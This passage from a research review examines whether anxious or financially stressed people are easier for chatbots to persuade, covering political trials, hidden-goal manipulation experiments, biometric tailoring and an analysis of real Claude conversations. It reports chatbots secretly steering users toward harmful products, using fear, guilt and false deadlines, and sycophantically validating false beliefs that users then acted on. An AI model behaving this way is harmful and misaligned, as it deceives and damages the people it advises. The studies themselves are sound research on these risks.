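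After each conversation, participants rated how much it had changed their opinion. They reported more change if they trusted language models more, were more agreeable and extraverted, or had a greater "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy thinking hard. Neuroticism is not among these traits. The finding on need for cognition fits the results on factual claims quite well. People who enjoy thinking may take in more of what a chatbot tells them, so those who are easier to persuade aren't necessarily careless.

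The data are public, so anyone could now check whether people who struggled with their bills reported changing their minds more. Several features of the study would limit what the answer meant:

- There was no control chat. People in difficulty might report more change after any conversation, including one about the weather.
- Participants judged for themselves how much they had changed, and people are not very good at this.
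- Of the 2,644 people who registered, only 770 are in the final dataset. Four weekly sessions are a lot to ask of someone working irregular shifts or looking for a job.
- The models had no instruction to change anyone's mind. They had orders to point out fallacies in the user's first message, to keep replies to about 100 words and to stay on the topic.

Participants also imagined dividing €100 between themselves and a charity, and the researchers treated the amount they kept as a behavioural sign of persuasion. This measure is particularly unsuitable for studying hardship, because a person who can't pay the electricity bill has a good reason to keep the money even if the chatbot persuaded them.

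If a fifth of the sample had struggled with bills, that group would be about 150 people, enough to detect a large difference but not a small one. Despite these problems, Carrillo and colleagues collected better information about hardship than the much larger British studies report in their main articles.

### Would anxious people argue back less?

People may argue back less with an AI than with another person because it seems knowledgeable, answers every objection immediately, and never gets tired. It can also be pleasant to talk to. In the donation experiment, people rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable than the professional fundraisers.

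Anxiety could add to this. Gino and colleagues argue that anxious people have less confidence in their own judgement. If so, they may ask questions where a calmer person would object. For example, an anxious person told that a debt management plan is their best option might ask how to sign up rather than object that the fees look high.

However, arguing back may not protect people. Each objection lets a chatbot respond with more facts, and facts seem to persuade people. A user who doesn't mention the fees never hears the chatbot defend them, and may keep a doubt that stops them signing. Objections probably help most when they lead someone to leave the conversation or check the claim elsewhere.

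The existing trials are not well suited to showing whether anxious people tend to go along with a chatbot. Carrillo and colleagues wanted lively debates, so their website required a first message of at least 50 words and showed participants cards encouraging them to challenge the AI, for example by asking how certain it was. This would have partly hidden any natural tendency among anxious people to go along with it. The 2026 British experiments had no such cards, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that funded the work, does not allow the researchers to share most of the transcripts.

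A better test would make a random half of participants anxious before they talk to a chatbot that gives some bad advice. Raters who didn't know which participants were anxious could then count the objections in each transcript. The researchers would also need to measure how far each person's opinion moved, to see whether those who objected less were persuaded more.

### Few people choose to talk politics with a chatbot

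Participants in the 2026 experiments earned about £12 an hour for conversations that few of them would otherwise have had. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this problem in the 2025 study, citing work by Chen and colleagues at Yale on how hard it is to get people to engage with political chatbots. People are probably least willing to have long conversations packed with information, which are the most persuasive kind.

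Once people started a conversation, they stayed longer than they had to. In the 2025 study, they could collect their fee after two exchanges, but the average conversation had seven and lasted nine minutes. A campaign's main obstacle is therefore probably getting people to start a conversation.

That obstacle is lower for general-purpose chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to them every week, sometimes about politics, and that these conversations can change people's views.

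The trials pay everyone to have a conversation, so they can't show whether people with money worries start more of these conversations on their own.

### Conspiracy beliefs, where openness can help

In the political trials, moving towards a policy counts as neither good nor bad, but with conspiracy theories it is easier to say which direction is an improvement. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found that conversations with an AI lastingly reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, so the people who were easiest to persuade benefited most.

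The effect also extends to health. *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs Not Because of but Despite Being Perceived as AI* describes an experiment with 554 people, divided between a human condition, an AI condition and a control group. According to the paper, the chatbot's arguments reduced conspiracy beliefs even though people's awareness that they were talking to a machine made the arguments less persuasive.

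Anxious people might benefit especially from such conversations. In Albertson and Gadarian's experiments, anxiety drew people towards threatening stories, and the same tendency could lead someone worried about a vaccine to alarming claims about it. A chatbot that patiently explains what is wrong with those claims could then help that person more than it would help someone who had never taken them seriously. Anxious people also trusted health agencies more during an outbreak, so they might be more willing to trust a chatbot that seemed medically competent, even if they knew it was a machine.

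But more recent experiments by Costello and colleagues (2026) found that language models can also effectively convince people to believe conspiracies. To find out whether anxiety makes people easier to persuade in both directions, researchers could measure it beforehand, then randomly assign people to a chatbot that argues for a conspiracy theory or one that argues against it. If anxious people moved further than others towards the conspiracy theory but no further away from it, the likely explanation would be that threatening claims appeal to them more, rather than that they are easier to persuade in general.

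## Experiments in which AI tries to manipulate financial and emotional decisions

In the political trials, chatbots argued openly for a policy. A chatbot that gives advice can instead have a hidden goal, such as steering people to a loan that earns its owner a commission. Researchers have tested this by giving chatbots secret goals and having them advise people on investments, shopping, health supplements and personal problems.

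The chatbots changed many people's choices, particularly about money. We still don't know whether they changed distressed people's choices more. Participants in the largest project were not asked about their finances or mood, and a smaller project excluded people with a physical or mental illness.

### Nine studies with a hidden goal

Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They ran nine studies, covering investing, public policy and health supplements in each country.

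In the investing studies, participants believed they were trying out an AI investment platform. They divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between two invented funds. In the British and American versions, one fund tracked 500 large companies and might gain 8% in a good year or lose 2% in a bad one. The other invested in young technology companies and might gain or lose 25% or more.

The researchers then randomly split participants into three roughly equal groups:

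- One group talked to a chatbot that had instructions to promote one of the funds using specific manipulative tactics.
- Another talked to a chatbot with the same hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. It also had orders not to deceive people or make things up.
- The control group read information cards, which were one-sided too. They gave three arguments for one fund and three against the other.

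Afterwards, everyone divided the imaginary money again. They could also ask to see a financial adviser about applying their strategy to their own savings. They then received a bonus of about a dollar, which they could keep or invest in their chosen strategy. They believed an invested bonus could double, stay the same or halve. The researchers explained at the end that no money had actually been invested.

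The other studies followed the same pattern. People who discussed a policy could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus to an invented campaign group. People who discussed health chose between two invented supplements, one more effective and one with fewer risks, and could give up part of their bonus for a trial supply.

Akbulut and colleagues counted two kinds of change. People who initially preferred the other option counted as switching if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. People who were neutral or already agreed with the chatbot counted as strengthening their view if they moved at least halfway from their starting point to the end of the scale. For example, someone with 60% of their money in the promoted fund would have to raise it to at least 80%.

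### The biggest changes were in investment choices

These percentages come from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues published, combining the three countries:

| Outcome | Cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the promoted fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Strengthened preference for the promoted fund | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Invested some of the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
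| Switched sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Strengthened view on a policy | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Donated to a campaign | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Switched to the promoted supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Strengthened preference for the promoted supplement | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Gave up some bonus for a trial supply | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Both chatbots clearly changed what people did with their money in the investing studies. The small differences in donations and supplement trials were not statistically significant.

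The main weakness of these comparisons is that no participants talked to a neutral chatbot. Any conversation in which people could ask questions about the funds might have made some of them more decisive, whatever the chatbot's goal. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that talking to the chatbot may have helped people engage with the technical details.

The investment cards were also unusually bad at strengthening people's preferences, which made the chatbots look better by comparison. But the investment and policy cards were about equally good at making people switch, so weak cards can't explain why the chatbots did better at this on investments than on policy.

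The chatbots were least effective on health, where participants found them repetitive and not very knowledgeable. The chatbot without manipulative instructions did worse than the cards at strengthening preferences. Akbulut and colleagues think the model's built-in safety rules on health may have made its conversation stilted. A model with looser rules might be more effective, so this result is only weak evidence that people anxious about an illness would resist AI manipulation.

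### Changing a choice was not the same as causing harm

The chatbots promoted the safer fund to some people and the riskier fund to others, so switching was not necessarily a mistake. Investing the bonus was not necessarily a mistake either. Each dollar invested could gain a dollar or lose 50 cents, so investing was a good bet unless a fall was more than twice as likely as a rise.

Asking for a financial adviser could protect people, since a good adviser might talk them out of a bad plan. The share who asked was 17% with the cards and between 19% and 20% with the chatbots, but the difference was not significant.

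Akbulut and colleagues kept the stakes low because causing participants real harm would be unethical. Their studies are good evidence that a chatbot with a hidden goal can influence a financial choice. They don't show how many people would lose money as a result, or how much more those losses would hurt someone without savings.

### India differed from Britain and America

Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, Indian participants were more likely to commit money in the policy and health studies, even though fewer of them strengthened their views. British and American results differed from each other less often.

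The comparisons combined everyone in each country, including people who had only read the cards. They show how often people changed their minds or committed money, not how much of this was due to the chatbot, so they can't establish that people in India, a poorer country, were more susceptible to AI persuasion. For example, suppose 30% of Indians donate after reading the cards and 33% after talking to a chatbot, while the figures for Britons are 5% and 8%. Indians donate far more often, but the chatbot adds 3 percentage points in both countries.

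The policies, some of the funds and the size of the bonuses also differed between countries, so even a larger chatbot effect in India would be weak evidence that hardship makes people easier to persuade. Comparing richer and poorer people within each country would be a better test.

### More manipulation did not reliably work better

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish propensity (how often a model uses manipulative tactics) from efficacy (how much people change after talking to it). To measure propensity, they had another language model check the policy conversations for eight tactics, including frightening people, making them feel guilty, inventing a deadline and making false promises.

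The chatbot told to manipulate used at least one of these tactics in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the chatbot that had only a hidden goal. Yet the two changed people's views on policy about equally, and the same share of people donated after talking to each.

On other subjects, the manipulative instructions sometimes made the chatbot more effective, both at strengthening preferences for a fund and at strengthening or switching preferences for a supplement. The researchers did not count tactics in those conversations, so it's unclear which tactics, if any, made the difference.

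People were less likely to change their views in conversations where the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them in conversations where it blamed another group of people or cast doubt on what others had told them.

This neither supports nor refutes the suggestion by El-Sayed and colleagues that fearmongering works better on people prone to anxiety. The chatbot may have resorted to fear mainly with people who were already resisting. An average can also hide opposite reactions. If a fifth of participants were anxious, and fear moved them 5 points further but everyone else 3 points less, the average effect would fall by 1.4 points even though fear worked well on anxious people.

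The counts of tactics are also rough. The model that checked the conversations was correct on about 95% of clear examples, but agreed with human raters on only 57% of a deliberately difficult set.

How often a chatbot tries to manipulate distressed people (propensity) doesn't show how well the manipulation works on them (efficacy). A chatbot could try to frighten anxious users more often than others, which would be a process harm, without changing their minds any more than other users'. A company could also find that its chatbot treats everyone alike and wrongly conclude that everyone is equally affected.

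### No questions about debts, jobs or mood

The survey at the end of each study asked about people's attitudes to AI and skill in using it. In the investing studies, it also included six statements about financial risk and three questions on financial literacy, such as whether a single company's stock is usually safer than a fund. It did not ask about income, debts, job security or anxiety.

Financial literacy is a poor substitute for a measure of financial hardship, since many people who understand compound interest have little money. Participants responded to the statements about risk after the conversation, so someone whom the chatbot had just talked into the riskier fund might describe themselves as more willing to take risks.

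The researchers recruited participants from crowd-working platforms, where people do small online tasks for pay. Some participants were probably in financial hardship, but there is no way to tell which ones. The platforms are also likely to miss people who are too ill, busy or upset to sign up for an hour of online tasks, and people without reliable internet access.

The experiment also removed much of the pressure of financial hardship, because even participants who were behind on the rent were investing an imaginary $1,000. The payday study suggested that people short of cash make different choices mainly because they need the money now, and imaginary money can't meet that need. Akbulut and colleagues leave the manipulation of vulnerable people to future research.

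### A shopping assistant with a hidden favourite

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring harm in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They gave 233 people choices in which one option was clearly best and the other three were bad in different ways. They also included a neutral chatbot, which the DeepMind studies lacked.

Half of the participants went shopping for a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and clothes. Each time they read about an imaginary customer's needs and budget, then rated four unbranded options from 1 to 10. Apart from the best choice, the options resembled common commercial traps:

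- a suspiciously cheap product with few or no reviews, available only to pre-order, which did not really exist
- a product with more features than the customer needed, at a price above their budget
- a product that was cheap at first but needed a subscription, which eventually cost more than the customer could afford.

The other half advised an imaginary person with low self-esteem, a quarrel with a close friend or criticism at work. The best option was to deal with the problem actively and seek support. The harmful options were avoiding the problem, venting about it and blaming oneself.

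Participants then discussed the options for at least ten turns with one of three versions of GPT-4o. The neutral version was told to help them. The manipulative version had a hidden target option and was told it would earn 100 points if the person chose it, 50 if they chose another harmful option and none if they chose the best one. The third version had the same target and points, plus a list of psychological tactics such as flattery, urgency and guilt.

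| Change after the conversation | Neutral | Manipulative | Manipulative with tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping: towards a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Shopping: towards the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Personal problems: towards a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Personal problems: towards the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives somewhat different shopping figures, 35.8% for the neutral chatbot and 62.3% for the manipulative one. Both sets of figures show that the manipulative chatbots did a lot of harm. Some of the harmful shifts were from one bad option to another, so not all of them left people worse off. But the ratings also show harm. Ratings of the best product rose from 6.2 to 7.2 after a conversation with the neutral chatbot, and fell from 6.5 to 5.2 after one with the chatbot given the list of tactics.

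In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, the manipulative chatbot increased harmful shifts by nearly the same amount in shopping and in personal problems (33 and 30 percentage points, compared with the neutral chatbot). The researchers conclude that people were more susceptible when shopping, but harmful shifts were more common in shopping even with the neutral chatbot.

As in the DeepMind policy studies, extra tactics added little. A company may only need to give its chatbot a product to push, without teaching it high-pressure sales techniques. However, even the simpler manipulative chatbot had instructions to consider the person's beliefs, emotions and personality before replying, as did the one with tactics.

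### Most shoppers found the chatbot helpful

Sabour and colleagues argue that people are less suspicious of an AI assistant than of an advertisement, and participants' feedback mostly supports this. In the shopping conversations, 87% of people who talked to the manipulative chatbot described it as helpful, compared with 79% for the chatbot with tactics and 98% for the neutral one.

The researchers didn't ask directly whether the chatbots had an ulterior motive, but some people brought it up. Among shoppers, 29% of those who talked to the chatbot with tactics mentioned signs of influence, compared with 13% for the simpler manipulative chatbot and none for the neutral one. Obvious sales techniques may make a chatbot's manipulation easier to notice without making it more persuasive.

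If Gino and colleagues were right about anxiety and biased advice, such signs would put off calm customers more than anxious ones. Neither Sabour and colleagues nor the DeepMind studies tested this.

### Weak evidence on self-esteem and unemployment

Sabour and colleagues looked for personal characteristics associated with harmful choices. They scored each decision as −1 for a harmful shift, 0 for no change and 1 for a shift towards the best option, then estimated how the scores varied with personality, self-esteem, social support, employment and other factors.

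In shopping decisions, people with lower self-esteem made more harmful shifts (p = 0.03). A ten-point difference on the self-esteem questionnaire was associated with a difference of about 0.2 in the score, compared with 0.59 for talking to the manipulative chatbot instead of the neutral one. This fits the better-supported finding in research on advice that less confident people rely on advice more. But people's confidence in their initial ratings made no clear difference.

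The paper also reports that unemployed people made more harmful financial choices, and suggests that financial strain could be the reason. The evidence is very weak. The result was not significant at the usual level (p = 0.08). The group, labelled "others" in the results table, contained everyone without a full-time or part-time job, which could include students and retired people. Only 14 of the shoppers were in this group, and nine of them talked to a manipulative chatbot.

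Emotional stability, which is low in anxious people, had no apparent relationship with harmful shifts in decisions about shopping or personal problems, but again the questionnaire measured it with only two questions.

Even the result for self-esteem may be a coincidence. The analysis tested 27 personal and situational factors in each of the two settings, or 54 tests in all. Two results were significant, and about three would be expected by chance if none of the factors mattered.

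A more basic problem with treating any of these factors as moderators is that the analysis estimated one association for each factor across all three chatbots. It did not test whether the manipulative chatbots affected people with low self-esteem more than the neutral chatbot did. People with low self-esteem might be worse at choosing fitness trackers, whichever chatbot advises them.

Suppose people with low self-esteem make harmful shifts 40% of the time with the neutral chatbot and 70% with the manipulative one, and everyone else makes them 25% and 55% of the time. Low self-esteem is then associated with worse choices, but manipulation adds 30 percentage points in both groups. Sabour and colleagues' data could show whether this happened, although 116 shoppers are too few for a precise answer.

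Two features of the study would also tend to hide any effect of distress. To protect participants, the researchers excluded people who said they had a physical or mental illness, which probably removed many of the most anxious. Participants also chose for an imaginary customer with a fixed budget, so their own finances were not directly relevant to the decision.

### Does it help a chatbot to know how someone feels?

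All three of Sabour and colleagues' chatbots received participants' personality scores, including emotional stability. The manipulative ones also had instructions to consider weaknesses that might go with those personality traits. But no group talked to a manipulative chatbot that lacked the scores, so the study can't show whether having them made the chatbots more persuasive.

In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested more intrusive information, heart rate and pupil size. A virtual reality headset measured both while 24 people at an Australian university talked to GPT-4 Turbo. Each person chose four topics on which they held a clear view, such as AI ethics or the cost of living, and the chatbot argued against their view on each topic for six to eight minutes.

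In two of the four conversations, the chatbot received the physical measurements after each turn, along with instructions to work out the person's state and adapt its tone. Participants did not know about this until halfway through the session, when the researchers told them that the chatbot could read their heart rate and pupils.

While the sensing was secret, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 on a seven-point scale when it had the measurements, compared with 2.33 when it did not. However, people can find an argument persuasive without changing their minds. One participant thought the chatbot's points were quite valid but said they had not changed their mind because they already felt strongly about the subject.

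Wei and colleagues therefore also compared people's opinions before and after each conversation. Over the whole session, opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position when it had the measurements (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). People moved at least one point towards it in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and 12 of 46 without. So there was some actual persuasion, but the estimated effect is much smaller than the difference in ratings and very uncertain.

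After people were told about the sensing, the chatbot's advantage in perceived persuasiveness shrank to 0.33 points, which was not significant, but there was no clear change in how far opinions moved. The announcement always came halfway through, so tiredness or practice could also have affected the ratings. If the pattern is real, a warning might lead people to rate a chatbot as less persuasive without protecting them from its influence.

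The experiment doesn't show that the chatbot read anyone's emotions correctly. A racing heart can mean fear, excitement or irritation. The chatbot also received the measurements at the same time as the instructions to adapt, so either might explain the results. When it had both, it asked fewer questions and made more flat assertions. Telling the chatbot to be more assertive might have worked just as well without any sensors.

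A fairer test would give some participants a chatbot with the same instructions but someone else's heart rate. If it were as persuasive as the chatbot with the participant's own heart rate, then information about how the person felt would not be adding to its persuasiveness. If the real measurements did help, researchers could then test whether they helped more with anxious people, but 24 participants are far too few to show this.

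### Tailored messages left out neuroticism

A chatbot could also tailor its message to someone's lasting personality. In *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026) had GPT-4 write pairs of messages recommending things such as a flu vaccine, a smartwatch or a music festival. One message in each pair was tailored to people high in a personality trait and the other to people low in it. Across three studies, 618 people in China compared the messages.

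At first the tailoring mostly failed. People high and low in a trait differed in their preferences for only one of the four combinations of trait and product. GPT-4 had focused too much on style and too little on substance, for example by selling a smartwatch to imaginative people as a work of art while saying little about what it did. When the researchers made both messages cover the same main features, tailoring worked much more consistently. In the last study, people's preferences matched their personality on 16 of 18 measures.

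These studies tested openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, but not neuroticism, the remaining Big Five trait and the one closest to trait anxiety. They also excluded anyone who reported a history of psychiatric disorder, and most participants were graduates in their twenties. They therefore provide no evidence that tailoring a message to anxious people would make it more persuasive to them.

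They don't measure attitude change either. Participants said which of two messages was more persuasive, made them feel more positive or made them more likely to act. Someone can strongly prefer one smartwatch advertisement to another without intending to buy the watch. This may partly explain why Xu and colleagues found clear benefits from tailoring, whereas personal information added less than half a point in the large British trials, which measured opinions before and after each conversation.

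Some styles also appealed to people regardless of their personality. Everyone tended to prefer a warm, caring appeal for disaster relief, and these shared preferences were often stronger than the effects of matching messages to personality. A calm, reassuring message about debt might likewise appeal to most people in debt, anxious or not, so a lender might gain little from finding out which customers were anxious.

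### An anxious chatbot for anxious people

A chatbot can match both its message and its manner to the user. In the first experiment in *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, 2026), 89 people chatted with two versions of GPT-4, one that wrote like an anxious person and one that wrote like a calm one. The participants knew that both were AI. Afterwards they rated how similar, close and understood they had felt, and completed a questionnaire that included questions about symptoms of anxiety.

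Overall, people felt closer to the calm chatbot. But the more anxious they were, the closer they felt to the anxious one (a correlation of 0.30), while anxiety made no clear difference to how close they felt to the calm one. More anxious people also wrote a higher proportion of negative messages to the anxious chatbot than to the calm one. In a later experiment with 100 people, 64% felt closer to a chatbot that imitated their own personality than to one with the opposite personality.

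None of this research measured persuasion, because the chatbots weren't trying to change anyone's mind. Feeling close to a chatbot could make people trust its advice, but a chatbot that sounds anxious might also seem less competent. In Albertson and Gadarian's experiments, anxious people put more trust in those who could deal with the threat, and a chatbot that shares a user's worry about debt may not seem able to help with it.

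Matching could instead increase exposure if anxious people kept returning to a chatbot that seemed to understand them. Castiello and colleagues asked participants whether they would chat with each version again, but when they analyzed the answers separately, the link with anxiety came mainly from those about feeling similar and understood. They did not track whether participants came back.

Research on charity appeals also suggests that people can feel closer to a chatbot without being more persuaded by it. In two sets of experiments by Genç and colleagues (2025 and 2026), which Wei and colleagues summarize, changing a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality affected how much people trusted and empathized with it, but their donations did not consistently change to match.

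## What 1.5 million real conversations show about vulnerable users

The manipulation experiments either left out the most distressed people or did not identify them. Records of ordinary chatbot use include people in the middle of a breakdown or an eviction, but these people were not randomly assigned to use a chatbot, so it is hard to tell what the chatbot changed.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,499,397 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain both worked at Anthropic. Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, judgements or actions were more common when the user seemed vulnerable. But this doesn't show that vulnerable people are easier to persuade, because the link has several other plausible explanations.

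### How a model rated the conversations

To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models read the conversations for them, in four steps:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, removed conversations with little bearing on the question, such as routine technical help, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the total.
2. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales.
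3. The same model wrote a short description of what the user and the chatbot had done.
4. Software grouped similar descriptions into clusters, and a model summarized each cluster without identifying anyone.

Three of the scales measure the potential for distortion:

- **Reality distortion potential.** The chatbot could give the user a false picture of the facts. In one severe example from the rating instructions, a user wants to invest their life savings in Bitcoin based on the phases of the moon, and the AI encourages them.
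- **Value judgement distortion potential.** The user leaves moral judgements to the chatbot, such as whether their partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion potential.** The user leaves personal decisions or actions to the chatbot, for example by sending a breakup message exactly as it wrote it.

The other four scales cover conditions that might make distortion more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability.

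| Vulnerability | The user's situation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stable, with adequate support | Slightly nervous about asking for a raise |
| Mild | Under some stress but coping well | Heartbroken after a breakup, but seeing friends |
| Moderate | In acute distress, facing major disruption or less able to make decisions | Repeatedly seeking reassurance about a feared illness |
| Severe | In an acute crisis or immediate danger | Facing several crises at once and having suicidal thoughts |

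This scale combines conditions that the earlier sections treated separately. Grief, panic and eviction can all count as severe vulnerability, while someone who has lost their job but is coping well would probably count as mild. The rating also depends on what the user reveals, so a person who fears redundancy but asks only for help with a spreadsheet would look stable.

### Severe cases were rare

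About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. The clusters for moderate and severe vulnerability together contained 31,222 conversations, about 2% of the sample.

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds of severe distortion potential were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. When moderate cases were included, action distortion potential was the most common kind, at about 0.9%, compared with about 0.5% for each of the others.

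Small percentages can still mean many conversations. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, Sharma and colleagues estimate that 76,000 would have severe reality distortion potential and 300,000 would involve a severely vulnerable user.

These figures count conversations rather than people, so the proportion of users who are vulnerable could be higher or lower than one in 300. Someone in crisis may start ten conversations in a week and be counted ten times, while someone deep in debt who only asks for recipes may not be counted as vulnerable.

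The ratings are also imprecise. To check them, a person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. Being within one level is a lenient test, because a rater who always answered "mild" would pass it for every conversation except those rated "severe".

Occasional mistakes matter more when a category is rare. If the model wrongly rated one conversation in 1,000 as severely vulnerable, those errors would account for nearly a third of the one-in-300 figure. Some of the moderate ratings look doubtful. One cluster consists of long role-plays about fictional characters in crisis, where it is mostly unclear whether the users themselves were distressed.

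### Financial crises came with other crises

Relationship problems and mental health were the most common sources of vulnerability, followed by material problems and physical health. Sharma and colleagues also looked for dangers in users' surroundings. Most vulnerable users mentioned none, but some faced a basic needs crisis, such as a financial emergency or losing their home.

In the clusters that the researchers describe, money trouble appears alongside other problems:

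- One severe cluster contains conversations of 30 to more than 200 exchanges with people facing combinations of bereavement, medical emergencies, legal proceedings, financial collapse and unstable housing. Many had some support, such as a job, a therapist or a partner, but not enough to offset the crisis.
- In another, people had no one but the AI to turn to. Many were suicidal, some had suffered financial collapse, and they had rejected professional help.
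- A third involves active abuse. Some of these users were homeless or financially dependent on someone else, which can make it harder to leave.

The study therefore can't isolate the effect of economic hardship. If someone who is bereaved, suicidal and about to lose their home follows bad advice, any of these problems could be the reason. The study offers even less evidence about economic threat, because none of the vulnerability clusters it describes centres on fear of losing a job.

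The conversations show that some people in serious financial trouble talk to a chatbot at great length. Users also left real financial decisions to Claude. Money was a common subject in conversations with action distortion potential, though less common than personal relationships and careers.

### Why distortion potential rose with vulnerability

The share of conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential rose with each level of vulnerability. We would expect this if vulnerable people were more susceptible, but it could also happen if they were not.

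One reason is that the link is partly built into the rating instructions. The model had to rate reality distortion potential as more severe when the stakes were higher, and consider how much distress or harm the user might suffer. If two people received the same overconfident answer, the model could give a moderate rating to the distressed person's conversation and a lower one to the other.

The instructions define a financial decision as high-stakes if it involves more than $10,000 or more than a fifth of the person's assets. For someone with $1,000, the threshold is $200. This is a sensible measure of danger because a small loss hurts a poor person more. But it makes the same bad advice count as more distorting when the user is poor, even if rich and poor users are equally likely to believe it.

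The instructions also define vulnerability as a state that makes someone more susceptible to harm from AI, which a study of susceptibility would need to test rather than assume.

Rating errors could also strengthen the link, because one model rated both characteristics from the same transcript. In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 conversations, 100 involve a vulnerable user, and distortion potential is present in 5% of conversations with vulnerable users and 5% of the rest. If the model misclassified 20 dramatic but harmless conversations with stable users (2% of the sample) as both vulnerable and distorting, the apparent rate of distortion potential among vulnerable users would rise to 21%, about four times the rate among everyone else, which would stay at about 5%.

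The subject of the conversation may matter even more. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe distortion potential, compared with about 5% on health and less than 1% on software development. People in distress presumably talk more about their relationships and health, and less about code.

Suppose 8% of conversations about relationships and 1% of conversations about software have distortion potential, and these rates are the same for vulnerable and stable users. If vulnerable users spend 80% of their conversations on relationships and the rest on software, 6.6% of their conversations will have distortion potential. If stable users spend only 10% on relationships and the rest on software, 1.7% of theirs will. Vulnerable users would appear to face nearly four times the risk, even though both groups would face the same risk when asking about the same subject.

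Conversation length could have a similar effect. Many of the severe clusters involve dozens or hundreds of exchanges, which give users more time to reveal a crisis and the chatbot more opportunities to say something misleading.

These alternative explanations are a serious problem for measuring susceptibility, but less so for measuring exposure. If vulnerable people have more risky conversations because they ask about their marriages instead of their code, they still face more risk.

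Most risky conversations could involve people with mild or no signs of vulnerability, even if such conversations were much more common among vulnerable users. Suppose 15% of conversations with moderately or severely vulnerable users had distortion potential, compared with 1.2% of the rest. These rates are invented, but they give a plausible overall total. Vulnerable users would then account for about a fifth of the risky conversations, ten times their 2% share of all conversations.

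### Were vulnerable users more likely to act on what they heard?

Distortion potential is only the possibility of a distortion. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that one had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a decision.

They found such signs for reality distortion in 0.048% of all conversations, or about a tenth of those with moderate or severe reality distortion potential. In some, users accepted conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, then ended relationships or confronted people. Some lost money. Signs of distorted actions appeared in 0.018% of conversations. These users typically sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then regretted it because it didn't sound like them.

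Among conversations with at least moderate distortion potential, these signs became more common as vulnerability increased. This is the study's best evidence that vulnerable people are more susceptible, because everyone compared had a risky conversation, but it is still weak.

The biggest problem is that the researchers could count an action only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation. People who tell a chatbot about their crisis are probably more likely to tell it what they did next. Suppose 10% of both vulnerable and stable users act on bad advice. Of those who act, half of the vulnerable users report it but only a fifth of the stable users do. The researchers would see a rate of 5% among vulnerable users and 2% among stable users.

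The comparison also groups together conversations with moderate and severe distortion potential. If vulnerable users had a larger share of the severe ones, more misleading chatbot responses could explain why they acted more often, even if they were no easier to mislead than other users.

Signs of actual distortion were more closely linked to treating the AI as an authority and being emotionally attached to it than to vulnerability. This fits Albertson and Gadarian's finding that anxious people trust selectively, so a distressed person's view of the chatbot may matter more than their level of distress.

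### The chatbot mostly agreed with people

Reality distortion potential most often came from sycophantic validation, or telling users that their existing beliefs are right. The next most common source was false precision, such as giving an exact probability that an ex-partner will come back. The chatbot rarely made up information. Users usually asked for its agreement and built on it. In most of these conversations, the potential for distortion grew over time.

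Validation affects people who already agree with the chatbot, whereas in the political trials chatbots had the most effect on people who disagreed with them. Validation may not count as persuasion as defined here, because a chatbot can validate a view without trying to change anyone's mind.

Validation can still matter a great deal. A tenant might be 85% sure that her landlord is secretly entering her flat, and 97% sure after an evening with a chatbot that agrees with her. That is a rise of only 12 points, but it cuts her doubt from 15% to 3%, and that doubt may have been all that was stopping her from withholding the rent.

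A typical persuasion trial could miss this entirely. For example, two people might have the same debts, but one is inclined to take out another loan and the other to call a debt charity. If a chatbot encourages both and each moves 10 points towards what they already wanted to do, the average change in support for the loan is zero, even though one of them is now closer to a serious mistake. The DeepMind studies would be better at detecting this because they counted strengthened preferences separately from switches.

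If validation is the main mechanism, the harm to distressed people depends heavily on the ideas they bring to the conversation. In the payday study, people short of cash leaned towards getting money sooner. A chatbot that approves of whatever they propose would push them further in that direction, even if they were no more susceptible than other people. The effect on people with health anxiety is harder to predict. Someone who fears that a headache is a tumour also hopes that it isn't, and an agreeable chatbot might endorse either the fear or the hope, depending on how they phrase the question.

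Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential received a higher proportion of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief, which suggests that they hadn't noticed it was false. Ratings were much lower than average when users had acted against their own values, probably because many of them regretted it.

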